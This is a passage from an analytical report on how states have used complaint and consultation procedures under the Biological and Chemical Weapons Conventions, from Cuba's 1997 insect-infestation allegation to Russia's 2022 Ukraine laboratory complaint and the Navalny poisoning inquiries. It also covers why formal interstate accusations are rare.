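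Cuba's government tried to take the American explanation apart. Its April report, which The Militant, a left-wing newspaper, reprinted, stated that this type of aircraft had two dispersal systems, one for liquids and aerosols and one for solid particles, and no known smoke generator. Rodríguez Parrilla (1997), in *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*, added several technical objections:

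- International aviation rules did not mention smoke as a way to signal position, and an air traffic controller was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart.
- The American pilot had not reported the encounter to the controller. Cuba had recordings of their radio exchanges.
- The main tanks held 863 litres, enough for about six and a half hours, and the flight to Grand Cayman took five and a half. The pilot did not need to store fuel in the pesticide tank.

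These points cast doubt on the American story, though the fuel calculation is weaker than it looks, because it leaves a margin of about an hour and a pilot flying a small aircraft over open water might well have wanted more. Even if every objection was sound, together they showed at most that the aircraft could have released something other than smoke, not that it had released insects.

On 30 June 1997 Cuba asked Russia, one of the convention's three depositaries, to convene a formal consultative meeting. Cuba could choose among the three, and it could hardly have relied on the United States, another depositary, to press its case. The parties made arrangements on 31 July, and the meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August, 56 days after the request.

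### Three days in Geneva

About 80 parties attended the meeting, which the British ambassador Ian Soutar chaired. Some governments doubted that the BWC covered insect pests, because its text does not mention infestation, but they agreed to listen without settling the question. An American delegate, Donald Mahley, said the meeting was "not a gathering to define the convention".

The Cuban and American delegations each made a statement and then expanded on it. The Trench's reconstruction suggests that they and the other parties had only the first day to argue their positions. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already supplied the facts, and the meeting did not take the request further.

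The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) is barely two pages long and contains no finding on the accusation. Some parties thought the meeting had not had time to resolve everything. Others thought that holding it was enough to fulfil the duty to consult. The parties agreed that any of them could send written observations by 27 September, including comments from their own technical experts. Soutar and his six vice-chairs, from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia, would use these to try to clear up what remained.

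Twelve states sent observations, and Cuba and the United States responded to them. Soutar and his colleagues met three times between October and December. On 15 December he wrote to all parties that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. He also thought the experience showed the need for a stronger treaty with an effective protocol. The proceedings were confidential, and the parties published only the August report, so the public could not see how the twelve states weighed the evidence.

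### Why there was no technical verdict

To prove its case, Cuba needed to show that the aircraft had released more than smoke, that the substance contained *Thrips palmi*, and that the infestation descended from those insects. Its evidence for all three claims was that the pest had appeared in the same area two months after the aircraft.

The pest already lived elsewhere in the Caribbean, as Cuba acknowledged. Michael Parrella, an entomologist consulted by the Los Angeles Times, said that it often reached new areas in plant material and could even arrive on hurricanes. The date of its arrival is not entirely clear either. *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), a notice from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization, dates the first detection to March 1997, three months later than Cuba did, but that may only be the month in which Cuba notified the Food and Agriculture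 Organization.

Experts might have obtained better evidence by comparing the genes of the Cuban insects with those of other Caribbean populations, or by examining whether the aircraft's equipment could disperse live insects. The Trench points out that the United States did not request an independent genetic analysis, and that Cuba does not seem to have challenged it to prove that the spraying system could not have dispersed the insects. The meeting did not ask for specialized assistance, although the 1986 rules allowed it. Cuba also did not seek an investigation by the Secretary-General, who had a separate mandate to examine the alleged use of biological weapons.

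The first meeting came ten months after the flight, so some evidence had probably been lost for good. Even a faster meeting could not have reached a conclusion without a consensus that included both Cuba and the United States. Zanders argues that more technical advice would therefore not have changed the outcome. In *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*, published by The Trench, he calls this requirement a fundamental flaw in the design. He considers majority voting as a remedy, but notes that a vote would produce a collective judgment by governments, not a statement of fact.

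### The inspection body that never came into being

When Soutar wrote about an effective protocol, negotiators were already working on one. A group of governmental experts (VEREX) had studied the technical side of verification. In September 1994, the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition to the BWC. The Ad Hoc Group's drafts provided for declarations, visits and investigations, and for a new organization with a conference of all parties and a smaller Executive Council.

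The organization would have been able to refer cases to the United Nations. *Article V* (Sims, 1999) compared the October 1999 draft with the CWC and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), the 1996 agreement to ban nuclear explosions.

| | CWC | CTBT | Draft BWC protocol, October 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of parties | Must refer cases of particular gravity | May refer a case | May refer a case |
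| Executive Council | Must refer cases of particular gravity and urgency | May refer urgent cases | May refer particularly grave and urgent cases |
| Recipient | General Assembly and Security Council | United Nations | Not agreed: either or both of those bodies, or the UN's "relevant organs" |

The draft thus allowed the new organization to refer cases but did not require it to. Some governments also wanted to distance the protocol from the Security Council. They preferred to call the conference's recommended response "joint" rather than "collective" measures, because "collective" reminded them of measures the Council had authorized. The negotiators also dropped the word "sanctions" from the article's title. Even so, a permanent body could have brought a case to the Council with its own inspectors' findings.

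In spring 2001 the Ad Hoc Group's Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text. On 25 July Mahley, who had answered Cuba's accusation four years earlier, announced that the United States rejected the text. The US government argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect, and that inspections could expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The parties suspended the conference for a year and, when they returned, agreed only to hold annual meetings. They did not resume the negotiations.

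The American argument had some merit, because inspectors could easily mistake a small weapons laboratory for a vaccine laboratory. Sverdlovsk would have been easier to investigate, since early access to the patients and autopsies would have helped investigators test the meat story even if they had never entered Compound 19. The Soviet Union might have refused them access, but it would then have had to justify refusing as well as defend its story.

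### Did quiet consultation serve the parties well?

The Cuban case is the best argument for this kind of meeting. Cuba made its accusation before about 80 governments, and the United States had to answer in front of them. Neither country pursued the matter afterwards. The Trench concludes that the meeting managed the conflict well, even though it did not settle whether an attack had taken place. A Security Council debate would probably have been more hostile and no more informative, since the United States could have vetoed an investigation.

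Consultation may also limit the damage from accusations that nobody can prove. Raymond Zilinskas, a microbiologist who had served on UN inspection missions in Iraq, reviewed 12 Cuban allegations made since 1962. According to the journalist Tamayo, Zilinskas found them impossible to disprove but thought Cuba's repeated charges might be weakening efforts to control biological weapons.

A broader defence of the treaty is that few people have died in biological attacks. An article from the Indian defence think tank IDSA (2016) counts fewer than 100 deaths from the deliberate use of disease or toxins in the BWC's first 41 years, compared with about 2,000 from chemical warfare and terrorism in the Middle East in the CWC's almost 20 years. Only the CWC has an inspectorate, so the comparison is a reason not to assume that inspectors prevent attacks. But deaths are a poor measure of compliance with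 the BWC, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of weapons as well as protecting people from their use. A state can build a large arsenal without killing anyone, and a count of deliberate attacks leaves out the Sverdlovsk victims, who died because of an accident.

The Soviet Union secretly maintained and expanded its biological weapons programme for decades, according to Infection Control Today. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the BWC* describes the convention without monitoring as effectively "a gentleman's agreement". For example, after the Soviet government gave a false answer in 1980, the United States could repeat its question or make a public accusation, but it could not send anyone to look.

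Private diplomacy later had some success. After Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, the British and American governments pressed Soviet leaders directly about the programme, and the two sides began visiting each other's laboratories. Ken Alibek, another senior figure in the programme, visited American sites, realized that Soviet claims of a secret US programme were untrue, and defected in 1992. But these exchanges came a decade after Sverdlovsk, when the defectors had made denial harder and the Soviet system was breaking down.

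The lack of a body that could investigate early probably contributed more to the long delay than the American decision in 1980 to question the Soviet Union privately instead of making a public complaint. A complaint would have put the case on the public record and might have damaged the Soviet Union politically if it blocked an inquiry. But it would not have given anyone access to Sverdlovsk's patients, doctors or laboratories without Soviet consent.

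## What happened when a state first used the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint clause?

In 2022 Russia made its accusations against the United States and Ukraine in public and at the Security Council, then asked for a formal consultative meeting in Geneva. When that meeting ended without agreement, Russia returned to the Council and lodged the first complaint any state had made under Article VI of the BWC.

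### The claims about laboratories in Ukraine

The argument was about the purpose of the work in Ukrainian laboratories, since nobody disputed that the laboratories existed or that the United States had paid for work there. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States started the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme to secure leftover weapons and find civilian work for weapons scientists. Under a 2005 agreement with Ukraine's health ministry, the US Defense Department extended this cooperation to dangerous pathogens in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia had also taken part in such projects for nearly two decades, as the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, later reminded the Council.

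On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Russian defence ministry announced that it had found signs of an emergency clean-up meant to hide a military biological programme. According to Zanders, Ukrainian scientists were destroying pathogens on the advice of the World Health Organization, in case an attack or untrained soldiers released them. Russia also circulated documents that it described as captured and classified, but Zanders writes that many of them had been on public websites for years, including the site of the US embassy in Kyiv.

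In early February 2022, China and Russia issued a joint statement questioning whether American biological activities at home and abroad complied with the BWC, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. But Russia did not cite biological weapons in Ukraine as a reason for war before it invaded. President Vladimir Putin added that justification in April, according to the Lieber Institute's *Russia’s Allegations of U.S. Biological Warfare in Ukraine*.

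Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, presented the full case to the Council on 27 October. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, he made these claims:

- By 2020 the Pentagon had funded 30 Ukrainian laboratories in 14 towns and villages, and their work was closed to outsiders.
- An institute in Odessa held more cholera and anthrax samples than it was likely to need for peaceful purposes, since Ukraine had no mass outbreaks of either disease.
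- Researchers had studied how migratory birds and bats could spread disease, which would make the animals a means of delivery.
- Russian forces had found containers in the Kherson region that could spray biological agents, and there was an American patent for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes.

The quantities mattered most, because the treaty allows states to keep such agents for peaceful purposes. An inspector with access to the Odessa institute could have counted the samples and compared them with the institute's research and diagnostic work. The patent mattered little, because it did not show that anyone in Ukraine was building such a drone. Thomas-Greenfield answered the claim about birds and bats by saying that public health laboratories routinely study migratory animals, and that infected ones would threaten Ukraine as much as any other country.

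### Consultation in Geneva

By mid-May Russia had raised the matter at three Council meetings, but it does not seem to have consulted either accused government until 13 June. It then gave the United States ten days to answer questions. The United States replied on the tenth day that the attached documents were practically unreadable. It asked for better copies and promised to answer within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting, the first since Cuba's in 1997. The United States sent written answers on 22 August, four days before the meeting opened.

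The parties borrowed the rules of procedure of their 2016 review conference and gave the chair to Hungary, which had presided over it. This time they published the documents, but they again excluded outside organizations from the meeting. Eighty-nine parties took part, and the main session ran from 5 to 9 September.

Ukraine and the United States answered the questions they had received, but Russia kept raising new ones. On the first day of the main session, other delegations discovered that Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the meeting's outcome. Belarus, China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe eventually joined the statement.

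Russia clearly failed to persuade most of the other states, but it is less clear how many rejected its case outright. Western states generally dismissed the charges as disinformation, while an almost equally large group, mostly from the Global South and including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia and South Africa, spoke cautiously or tried to mediate. The Trench reports that a large majority of participating states rejected the case in their national statements, which may be too strong. The parties reported only that they had reached no consensus.

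Lawless (2026), in *The “Multi-Normative” Biological Weapons Convention*, still sees some value in the meeting because the parties reaffirmed their commitment to the ban on using biological agents against people. But nobody there had challenged the ban, and Russia's accusation relied on it as much as the American and Ukrainian replies did.

### The complaint and the proposed commission

Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October, in a letter that the UN circulated as document S/2022/796. The supporting dossier had grown to more than 300 pages. Norway, then an elected member of the Council, reviewed the documents and found that they consisted mostly of Russia's own assertions and interpretations. Norway thought the documents strongly suggested that US cooperation with Ukraine was peaceful.

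Russia attached a draft resolution to its letter. The final version, S/2022/821, would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate the complaint. These included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, which was not on the Council. The commission would have had to report by 30 November, two days after the BWC's ninth review conference opened in Geneva. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would investigate.

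Some members asked for the commission to have a precise mandate and structure because it would set a precedent for later cases under Article VI. According to Security Council Report, Russia held two rounds of negotiations and then put the draft to a vote without amending it.

A commission might also not have learned much. Zanders regards Nebenzia's single mention of "dispatching" it as the only hint that Russia intended visits to the laboratories. Investigators would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter any part of the country, including the regions that Russia occupied. Russian forces had controlled some of the laboratories for months, so nobody could have guaranteed that samples or papers found there were untouched.

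### Why the draft failed without a veto

On 2 November China and Russia voted for the draft, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour and received two, so the three negative votes did not count as vetoes. The abstentions alone were enough to defeat it, because the five permanent members could have supplied only five votes. Ghana's ambassador, presiding, announced that the draft had failed "to obtain the required number of votes", according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022).

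The elected members had agreed beforehand to abstain together so they would not appear divided. But a week earlier, Gabon had called for an impartial inquiry into Russia's allegations, and Ghana and Kenya had also sounded open to one. Before the vote, Security Council Report thought Gabon might support the draft.

Zanders infers from the president's wording that the Council treated the draft as a procedural matter. In his view, the members voted on whether to set up a commission and never considered the complaint itself. If he is right, nine members could order an investigation under Article VI even if a permanent member objected, because no member can veto a procedural decision.

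The inference is weak, however, because the president would have used the same words for a substantive draft that fell short of nine votes. Lawyers generally regard a decision to open an investigation as substantive, but the vote did not settle the question. Diplomats from several elected members later told Zanders that they shared his view, while at least one permanent member's legal experts disagreed.

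### What the abstaining states objected to

Nine of the ten elected members explained their votes. Gabon did not speak.

Mexico's delegate, Juan Gómez Robledo Verduzco, said that Mexico did not oppose the Council taking up a matter under Article VI, and that the lack of a precedent was no reason to dismiss a request. However, he said that Russia had not provided credible evidence. He thought it unrealistic to set up a commission, investigate and report within 28 days, and said that Russia should not serve on a body that claimed to be independent. He cited as a better example the commission that the Council created in 1999 to inspect Iraq's weapons programmes, which had detailed terms of reference.

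Most of the others also considered the evidence too weak. Albania, Brazil, Ireland and Norway said that Russia had not justified an investigation, and Ghana wanted what it called "a compelling prima facie case". Article VI sets no such threshold, but these members in effect applied one. Several added that a state should not bring the same evidence to the Council after failing to convince another body with it. Future Council members may cite these statements but are not required to.

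Norway and the United Arab Emirates had concerns about the process. Norway objected to Russia drafting the resolution on its own complaint, and said it was abstaining to protect future good-faith requests. The Emirates wanted broad agreement on when and how to use Article VI before the Council set a precedent. India preferred consultation between the states concerned. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022), Kenya made only general remarks about respecting the convention and taking credible allegations seriously.

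China, the only member to side with Russia, argued that the Geneva meeting had left questions unanswered and that a fair investigation could address them.

### Should Russia and the United States have voted?

Russia and the United States both voted, although Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI. The other members treated this as normal.

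The rule dates from a compromise at the UN's founding. The United States and Britain thought no Council member should judge its own case, even when the Council was considering enforcement. The Soviet Union opposed any weakening of the veto. The three agreed that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement but may vote on enforcement under Chapter VII.

Russia's draft seems to fall within the rule. It proposed only an investigation, which Article 34 in Chapter VI expressly allows, and it did not describe a threat to the peace or use other language typical of Chapter VII. Russia also accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking a treaty, and both denied it, which most people would call a dispute. A government that wanted to vote could reply that the Council has also created fact-finding missions under Chapter VII and often does not say which chapter it is acting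 under.

The draft resolution would still have failed in November 2022 if Russia and the United States had both abstained. It would have had one vote in favour, two against and 12 abstentions, and France or Britain could still have vetoed it if it had attracted enough support. The United States could therefore have abstained without risk and challenged Russia to do the same. It most likely chose not to because other states could have used the precedent against it in a later dispute.

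Council members once took the duty to abstain more seriously. Between 1946 and 1960 they abstained because of it in about a dozen cases. Britain did so over its dispute with Albania about the Corfu Channel, and India and Pakistan did so while the Council considered the conflict between them. The practice then faded. In 1976 France vetoed a draft resolution about Mayotte, an island that the Comoros claimed, and several members objected that France had no right to vote. The Council's president replied that members must raise such challenges before a vote. In February 2022 a draft resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine received 11 votes in favour, but Russia vetoed it. Only Norway said that Russia should have abstained, and it did so after the vote.

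The obligatory abstention rule is probably still in force despite decades of neglect. Neglect could have abolished it only if UN members had accepted the change, and governments keep objecting. Germany and the five Nordic countries invoked the rule in 2023. The legal scholar Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, also considers it important again, particularly because of the war in Ukraine.

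The harder problem is who decides when the rule applies. In 1971 the International Court of Justice said that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and that certain members are parties to it. The permanent members have long claimed a veto over whether a question is procedural, so an accused permanent member could veto a decision to take its vote away.

The international law specialist Andreas Zimmermann argues that the veto cannot extend this far, because otherwise the duty to abstain would be meaningless. In 1950 the jurist Hans Kelsen went further and wrote that a vote cast in breach of this duty "must not be counted". The Council has never formally voted on any of these questions. To enforce the duty, the other permanent members would have to help override one of their own, knowing that others could later do the same to them.

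### Did the procedure work?

The complaint process arguably worked. Russia, which was at war, made a poorly supported accusation, and elected members of the Security Council from Europe, Africa, Asia and Latin America declined to back it. Russia therefore did not get a commission on which it would have judged its own evidence. The United States did not have to veto an investigation of itself, which Russia could have presented as a sign of guilt.

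But nobody neutral had examined the evidence. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russia took advantage of this, dismissing the UN's assessment because it relied on Ukraine's own declarations, which the UN could not verify. The Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but Russia had not alleged any use. The only assessments left were national ones, including those of Norway and the United Kingdom, which both supported Ukraine in the war.

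Russia also gained a platform at the Council, where it presented the laboratories in May as a justification for the war. Its formal complaint led to two more meetings in the autumn. The dispute then spread to the BWC's review conference, where Russia refused to acknowledge the outcomes of the Geneva meeting and the Council vote. The parties had to give up their usual final declaration on how the treaty was working. In August 2023 Russia raised the laboratories again in a BWC working group. It argued that its questions were still open because the Geneva meeting had not reached consensus, and said it could restart the consultations if it obtained new evidence.

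The argument that the procedure worked is therefore only half convincing. Council members rejected a weak complaint, and most gave reasons based on the evidence. But a good procedure must also let a strong complaint through, and the Convention's probably would not have. Even if Russia's dossier had persuaded all ten elected members, the United States, Britain or France could still have vetoed the investigation.

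An impartial examination would probably not have satisfied Russia, which had begun drafting its protest before the Geneva meeting ended. But it might have satisfied governments such as Gabon and Ghana, which had called for independent fact-finding, and Russia would have found it harder to keep claiming that nobody had answered its questions.

### Compliance talks since 2022

During the Council debates, Brazil, India and Mexico called for a way to verify compliance with the BWC, and Ghana wanted a body to implement the treaty. In February 2022, Russia and China had also urged the United States to support resuming the negotiations that collapsed in 2001 on a binding protocol with verification.

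The review conference that ended in December 2022 set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and the group's agenda includes compliance and verification. The group is also discussing two new mechanisms, one for international cooperation and assistance and one for reviewing scientific developments. Neither would investigate a suspected violation. The conference encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to CBW Events, a website that reports on the convention's meetings.

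The group missed that date. At its eighth session, in February 2026, delegates were still discussing paragraphs on compliance and verification. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, was visibly frustrated by how hard it was to get them to compromise. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that he firmly disagreed when Russia's delegation suggested that this was only a "first reading" of the text.

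CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the session closed on 13 February with a procedural report and that Meyer circulated another version of the draft decision. The group therefore began its ninth session on 17 August 2026 without an agreed mechanism for compliance or verification. Russia's remark in February could have slowed the talks, but Russia was not rejecting verification, which it says it supports. Russia alone also cannot explain the delay, because the group is seeking consensus and any delegation can hold up the text.

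## Why do states so rarely accuse one another formally?

Russia's complaint of October 2022 appears to be the only one that any state has brought under Article VI of the BWC. This may be partly because biological weapons are hard to prove and because a veto can block any investigation by the Security Council. But outside trade, the main exception, governments also hesitate to accuse one another under treaties that have inspectors, expert committees or a court, where a complaint does not have to start at the Council.

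| Procedure | Cases between states | Period or date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and political rights covenant, Article 41 | None | To January 2024 |
| Torture convention, Article 21 | None known | To January 2024 |
| Racial discrimination convention, Article 11 | Three, all from 2018 | To January 2024 |
| European Court of Human Rights | 15 pending | Court's report for 2025 |
| CWC challenge inspections | None known | 1997 to 2026 |
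| CWC clarification requests through the Executive Council | At least two states questioned, Sudan and Russia | 2025 to March 2026 |
| World Trade Organization disputes | More than 600 | Since 1995 |

Some of these procedures are more serious than others. A clarification request is only a question, while a case at the European Court can end in a binding judgment. But the gap between trade and everything else is too wide for differences in definition to explain.

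### Human rights committees

Human rights treaties are a hard test of whether states will complain on principle, because a government that abuses its own citizens seldom harms other governments by doing so. ISHR, a Geneva organization that trains human rights advocates, lists seven UN treaties and protocols under which one party can complain about another to a committee of independent experts. States first used one of these complaint procedures in 2018, according to *Inter-state Complaints in International Human Rights Law*, published by BIICL, a London research institute.

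According to Alston's human rights textbook (2024), no state has ever used the interstate complaint procedure of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the oldest of the general treaties, though the drafters thought it potentially important. The torture convention's procedure also seems never to have been used. Both procedures work only between states that have declared that they accept them, so a government can avoid complaints by not making the declaration, but it must then give up the right to bring them.

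The racial discrimination convention requires no such declaration, and the complaining state need not show that it was harmed. Its procedure still went unused for over 50 years, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Towards an Amicable Solution in the Universal Human Rights System*. Then, in March and April 2018, Qatar filed complaints against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Palestine filed one against Israel. If the committee accepts such a case, a five-person conciliation commission offers to mediate and then reports on the facts with recommendations.

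Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had cut ties with Qatar in June 2017, and Qatar argued that both were discriminating against its citizens. The committee accepted both cases in 2019. The Gulf states reconciled in January 2021, the commissions suspended their work that March at Qatar's request, and neither case produced findings on the merits. The complaints may have added some pressure, but the settlement that ended the boycott covered far more than discrimination.

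Palestine's case went further and took much longer. Palestine filed it on 23 April 2018, and the committee set up a commission on 30 November 2021. The commission's report is dated 21 August 2024, more than six years after the complaint (United Nations, 2024). Israel rejected the whole process as "devoid of minimal legal basis" in its response, *CERD Ad hoc "Conciliation Commission" Report* (2024). In December 2025 the committee, which could not impose sanctions itself, urged all parties to help carry out the recommendations, including through sanctions on people and groups that incite segregation (Scoop, *State Of Palestine V Israel*, 2025).

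In *Inter-State Communication under ICERD*, Tamada asks whether the procedure is turning from conciliation into collective enforcement, in which states would uphold the treaty on behalf of all its members. The 2018 cases are weak evidence of such a shift, because each complainant was defending its own people against a government with which it already had bad relations.

### The court in Strasbourg

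The European Court of Human Rights receives more interstate complaints, but still few. More are to be expected there, because any party can sue another without a further declaration and the judgments are binding. According to Pan.am, a news site summarizing the court's report for 2025, 15 interstate cases were pending and 12 of them related to conflicts, including four that Ukraine had brought against Russia. The court's *Statistics* (2026) gives a total of 53,450 pending applications on 1 January 2026, so about one in 3,600 was an interstate case, although a single one can concern thousands of victims.

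The share of formal accusations that comes from conflicts suggests that other governments hold back because they fear damaging relations. A state at war with its neighbour has little trade or goodwill left to protect. Cuba was in the same position when it accused the United States in 1997, as was Russia when it did so in 2022.

A binding judgment also does not guarantee a remedy. Russia ceased to be a party to the European convention in September 2022 and has refused to carry out the judgments the court has issued since. Four years later, the court was still working through cases against Russia, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Update on processing of applications against the Russian Federation* (2026).

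### The inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators tried to make it easy for a suspicious state to get the facts. Under Article IX, any party can request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on another party's territory. The suspected state must let the inspectors in, though it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

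The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Executive Council and director-general, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Council members vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The Council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. If 11 members don't vote, the inspection proceeds. On ordinary matters of substance, by contrast, the side that wants action needs 28 votes.

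Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention favour the accuser more strongly than almost any other arms control procedure, yet no party appears to have requested one in the 29 years since the treaty entered into force. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty in the convention's early years, but it never requested a challenge inspection there or in Syria. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), an article in a national security law journal, argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

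The three-quarters rule makes an inspection hard to stop, but the accuser still faces other obstacles and an uncertain outcome. It has to give the information behind its suspicion. The accused state may keep inspectors outside the final perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which is long enough to move a small quantity of chemicals. If the team finds nothing, the accused can claim that the OPCW has cleared it, and the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and may consider charging it for the inspection. If the team does find something, the Council still needs its usual two-thirds majority to act.

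The first state to request an inspection also sets a precedent that makes it easier for others to request one against it. Many governments have military or industrial sites that they would not want inspectors to enter at short notice. This may matter most for countries with large defence industries, which also have the best intelligence about other countries' weapons.

### Two rounds of questions about Navalny

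Parties to the CWC do use the milder procedure, the clarification request. A state can put questions directly to another party, which has ten days to answer, or ask the Executive Council to obtain the answer. European governments have tried both methods to question Russia about the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok-type nerve agent.

In October 2021, 45 states led by the United Kingdom asked Russia what it had done to investigate Navalny's poisoning. Russia had ten days to reply under the treaty, as Quinn (2021) reports in *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. On 7 October, Russia responded with its own questions to the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Sweden under the same article of the treaty, according to an assessment of their answers that Russia (2021) later circulated at the OPCW. It also separately demanded that Germany provide everything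 its government held on the case within ten days, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*.

The four governments answered, and Germany maintained that Russia already had what it needed to open an investigation. Germany and the United Kingdom also pointed out that Russia had still not properly answered the 45 states, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021). In November Russia reminded the United Kingdom of the duty to supply "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised". By then each side had accused the other of failing to meet the same obligation, and the public knew little more about the poisoning than before.

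The second round began after Navalny's death in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in an Ecuadorian frog. Four days later FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, noted that OPCW members had not yet started a formal investigation of Russia's chemical weapons. It urged the five countries to request a technical visit to verify their claims, and the United States and its OPCW partners to push for an investigation inside Russia.

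The five chose a clarification request, this time through the Executive Council. They submitted it on 5 March, and the chair forwarded it to Russia the same day, according to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline. The reply seems not to have resolved much, since France sent a further letter about the matter on 4 May, which the OPCW circulated to the Council's members in *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

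The accusation behind this polite question was serious. Germany (2026) told the Council that Russia had developed "a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme". According to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*, Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, suggested that somebody in the West could have added the toxin to the samples, and complained that the five had not explained how they obtained them. The Council decided only to keep the matter under consideration.

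Sudan's case followed a similar course. After the United States announced in 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons, Mauritania, Chad and Benin asked the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain clarification. The UK government's *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* also names Guinea-Bissau. Sudan replied and promised an investigation. In November 2026 the United Kingdom was still calling on Sudan to finish it and share the results, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

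### Who pays for a complaint, and who gains?

Economists would call this a collective action problem. Every party gains if someone stops a violator, but the state that complains bears most of the burden. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how this can keep every party silent.

Suppose ten states suspect another party to their treaty of cheating. A formal complaint has a one-in-four chance of stopping the violation, and stopping it would be worth 8 units to each of the ten. Each therefore expects to gain 0.25 × 8 = 2 units from a complaint, whoever makes it. The state that complains loses 5 units through damaged relations, staff time and exposed intelligence.

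- For the group, a complaint is worth 10 × 2 − 5 = 15 units.
- For the state that makes it, it is worth 2 − 5 = −3 units.

Each government would like a complaint to be made but hopes that another will make it. Let *n* be the number of states that benefit, *p* the chance of success, *v* the value of success to each state and *c* what a state loses by complaining. The group gains if *npv* is greater than *c*, but a single state gains only if *pv* is greater than *c*. In a treaty with many parties, *c* can be much larger than *pv* and still smaller than *npv*, so a complaint that would benefit the group may not be worth making for any single state.

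A state is even less likely to complain formally if it has a less burdensome option. Suppose it would lose 0.5 units by raising the matter privately and have a 15 per cent chance of success. It would expect to gain 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 units, more than from either silence or a formal complaint, so it would be sensible to choose the private approach. The treaty's members as a whole would get 12 − 0.5 = 11.5 units from that approach, 3.5 fewer than the 15 they would get from a formal complaint.

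A state with more at stake than the others can break the deadlock. If a neighbour of the violator valued success at 24 units, it would expect to gain 6 by complaining and lose 5, so it would complain alone. A coalition can also break the deadlock. If three states complained together and split the loss, each would lose about 1.7 units for an expected gain of 2. The joint requests over Navalny look like attempts at this, though a fourth state would still get the same benefit without sharing the loss.

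States that act together do not always face the same consequences. When 45 states questioned Russia in 2021, it sent counter-questions to only four of them. Russia could then put pressure on the governments that mattered most to the case without quarrelling with all 45. The Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *International Supervisory Mechanisms for Human Rights* also gives fear of reprisals and the delicacy of relations between states as reasons why they rarely complain.

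A formal complaint can also reveal intelligence to the accused state. The five governments could have filed one against Russia under the BWC in 2026, because the treaty also bans toxin weapons. But Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* explains that Russia could veto any Security Council investigation and would still see the evidence in the complaint. Russian officials had already been asking for the laboratory results. A government with a human source inside a weapons programme risks even more, since a detailed complaint might identify the source.

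Most of these procedures have a low chance of success. Israel rejected the commission's report, Russia rejected the five governments' findings, and the OPCW has obtained little from Sudan. When the Soviet Union gave its false explanation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1980, the United States had no realistic prospect of a better answer from the Council. Low expectations probably deter formal accusations more than fear of retaliation does, because governments regularly accuse their rivals in public. The United States was willing to accuse Iran, and Germany was willing to accuse Russia. They avoided only the most formal and demanding procedures, which would have been more burdensome and not much more likely to succeed.

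Contrary to the theory, states occasionally bring complaints over violations that did not harm them. In 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case in Strasbourg against the military government of Greece over its treatment of Greeks. The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019 over the persecution of the Rohingya. Voters or ministers evidently valued these cases for their own sake. The Gambia also had the support of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which helped with the cost.

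### Why trade is different

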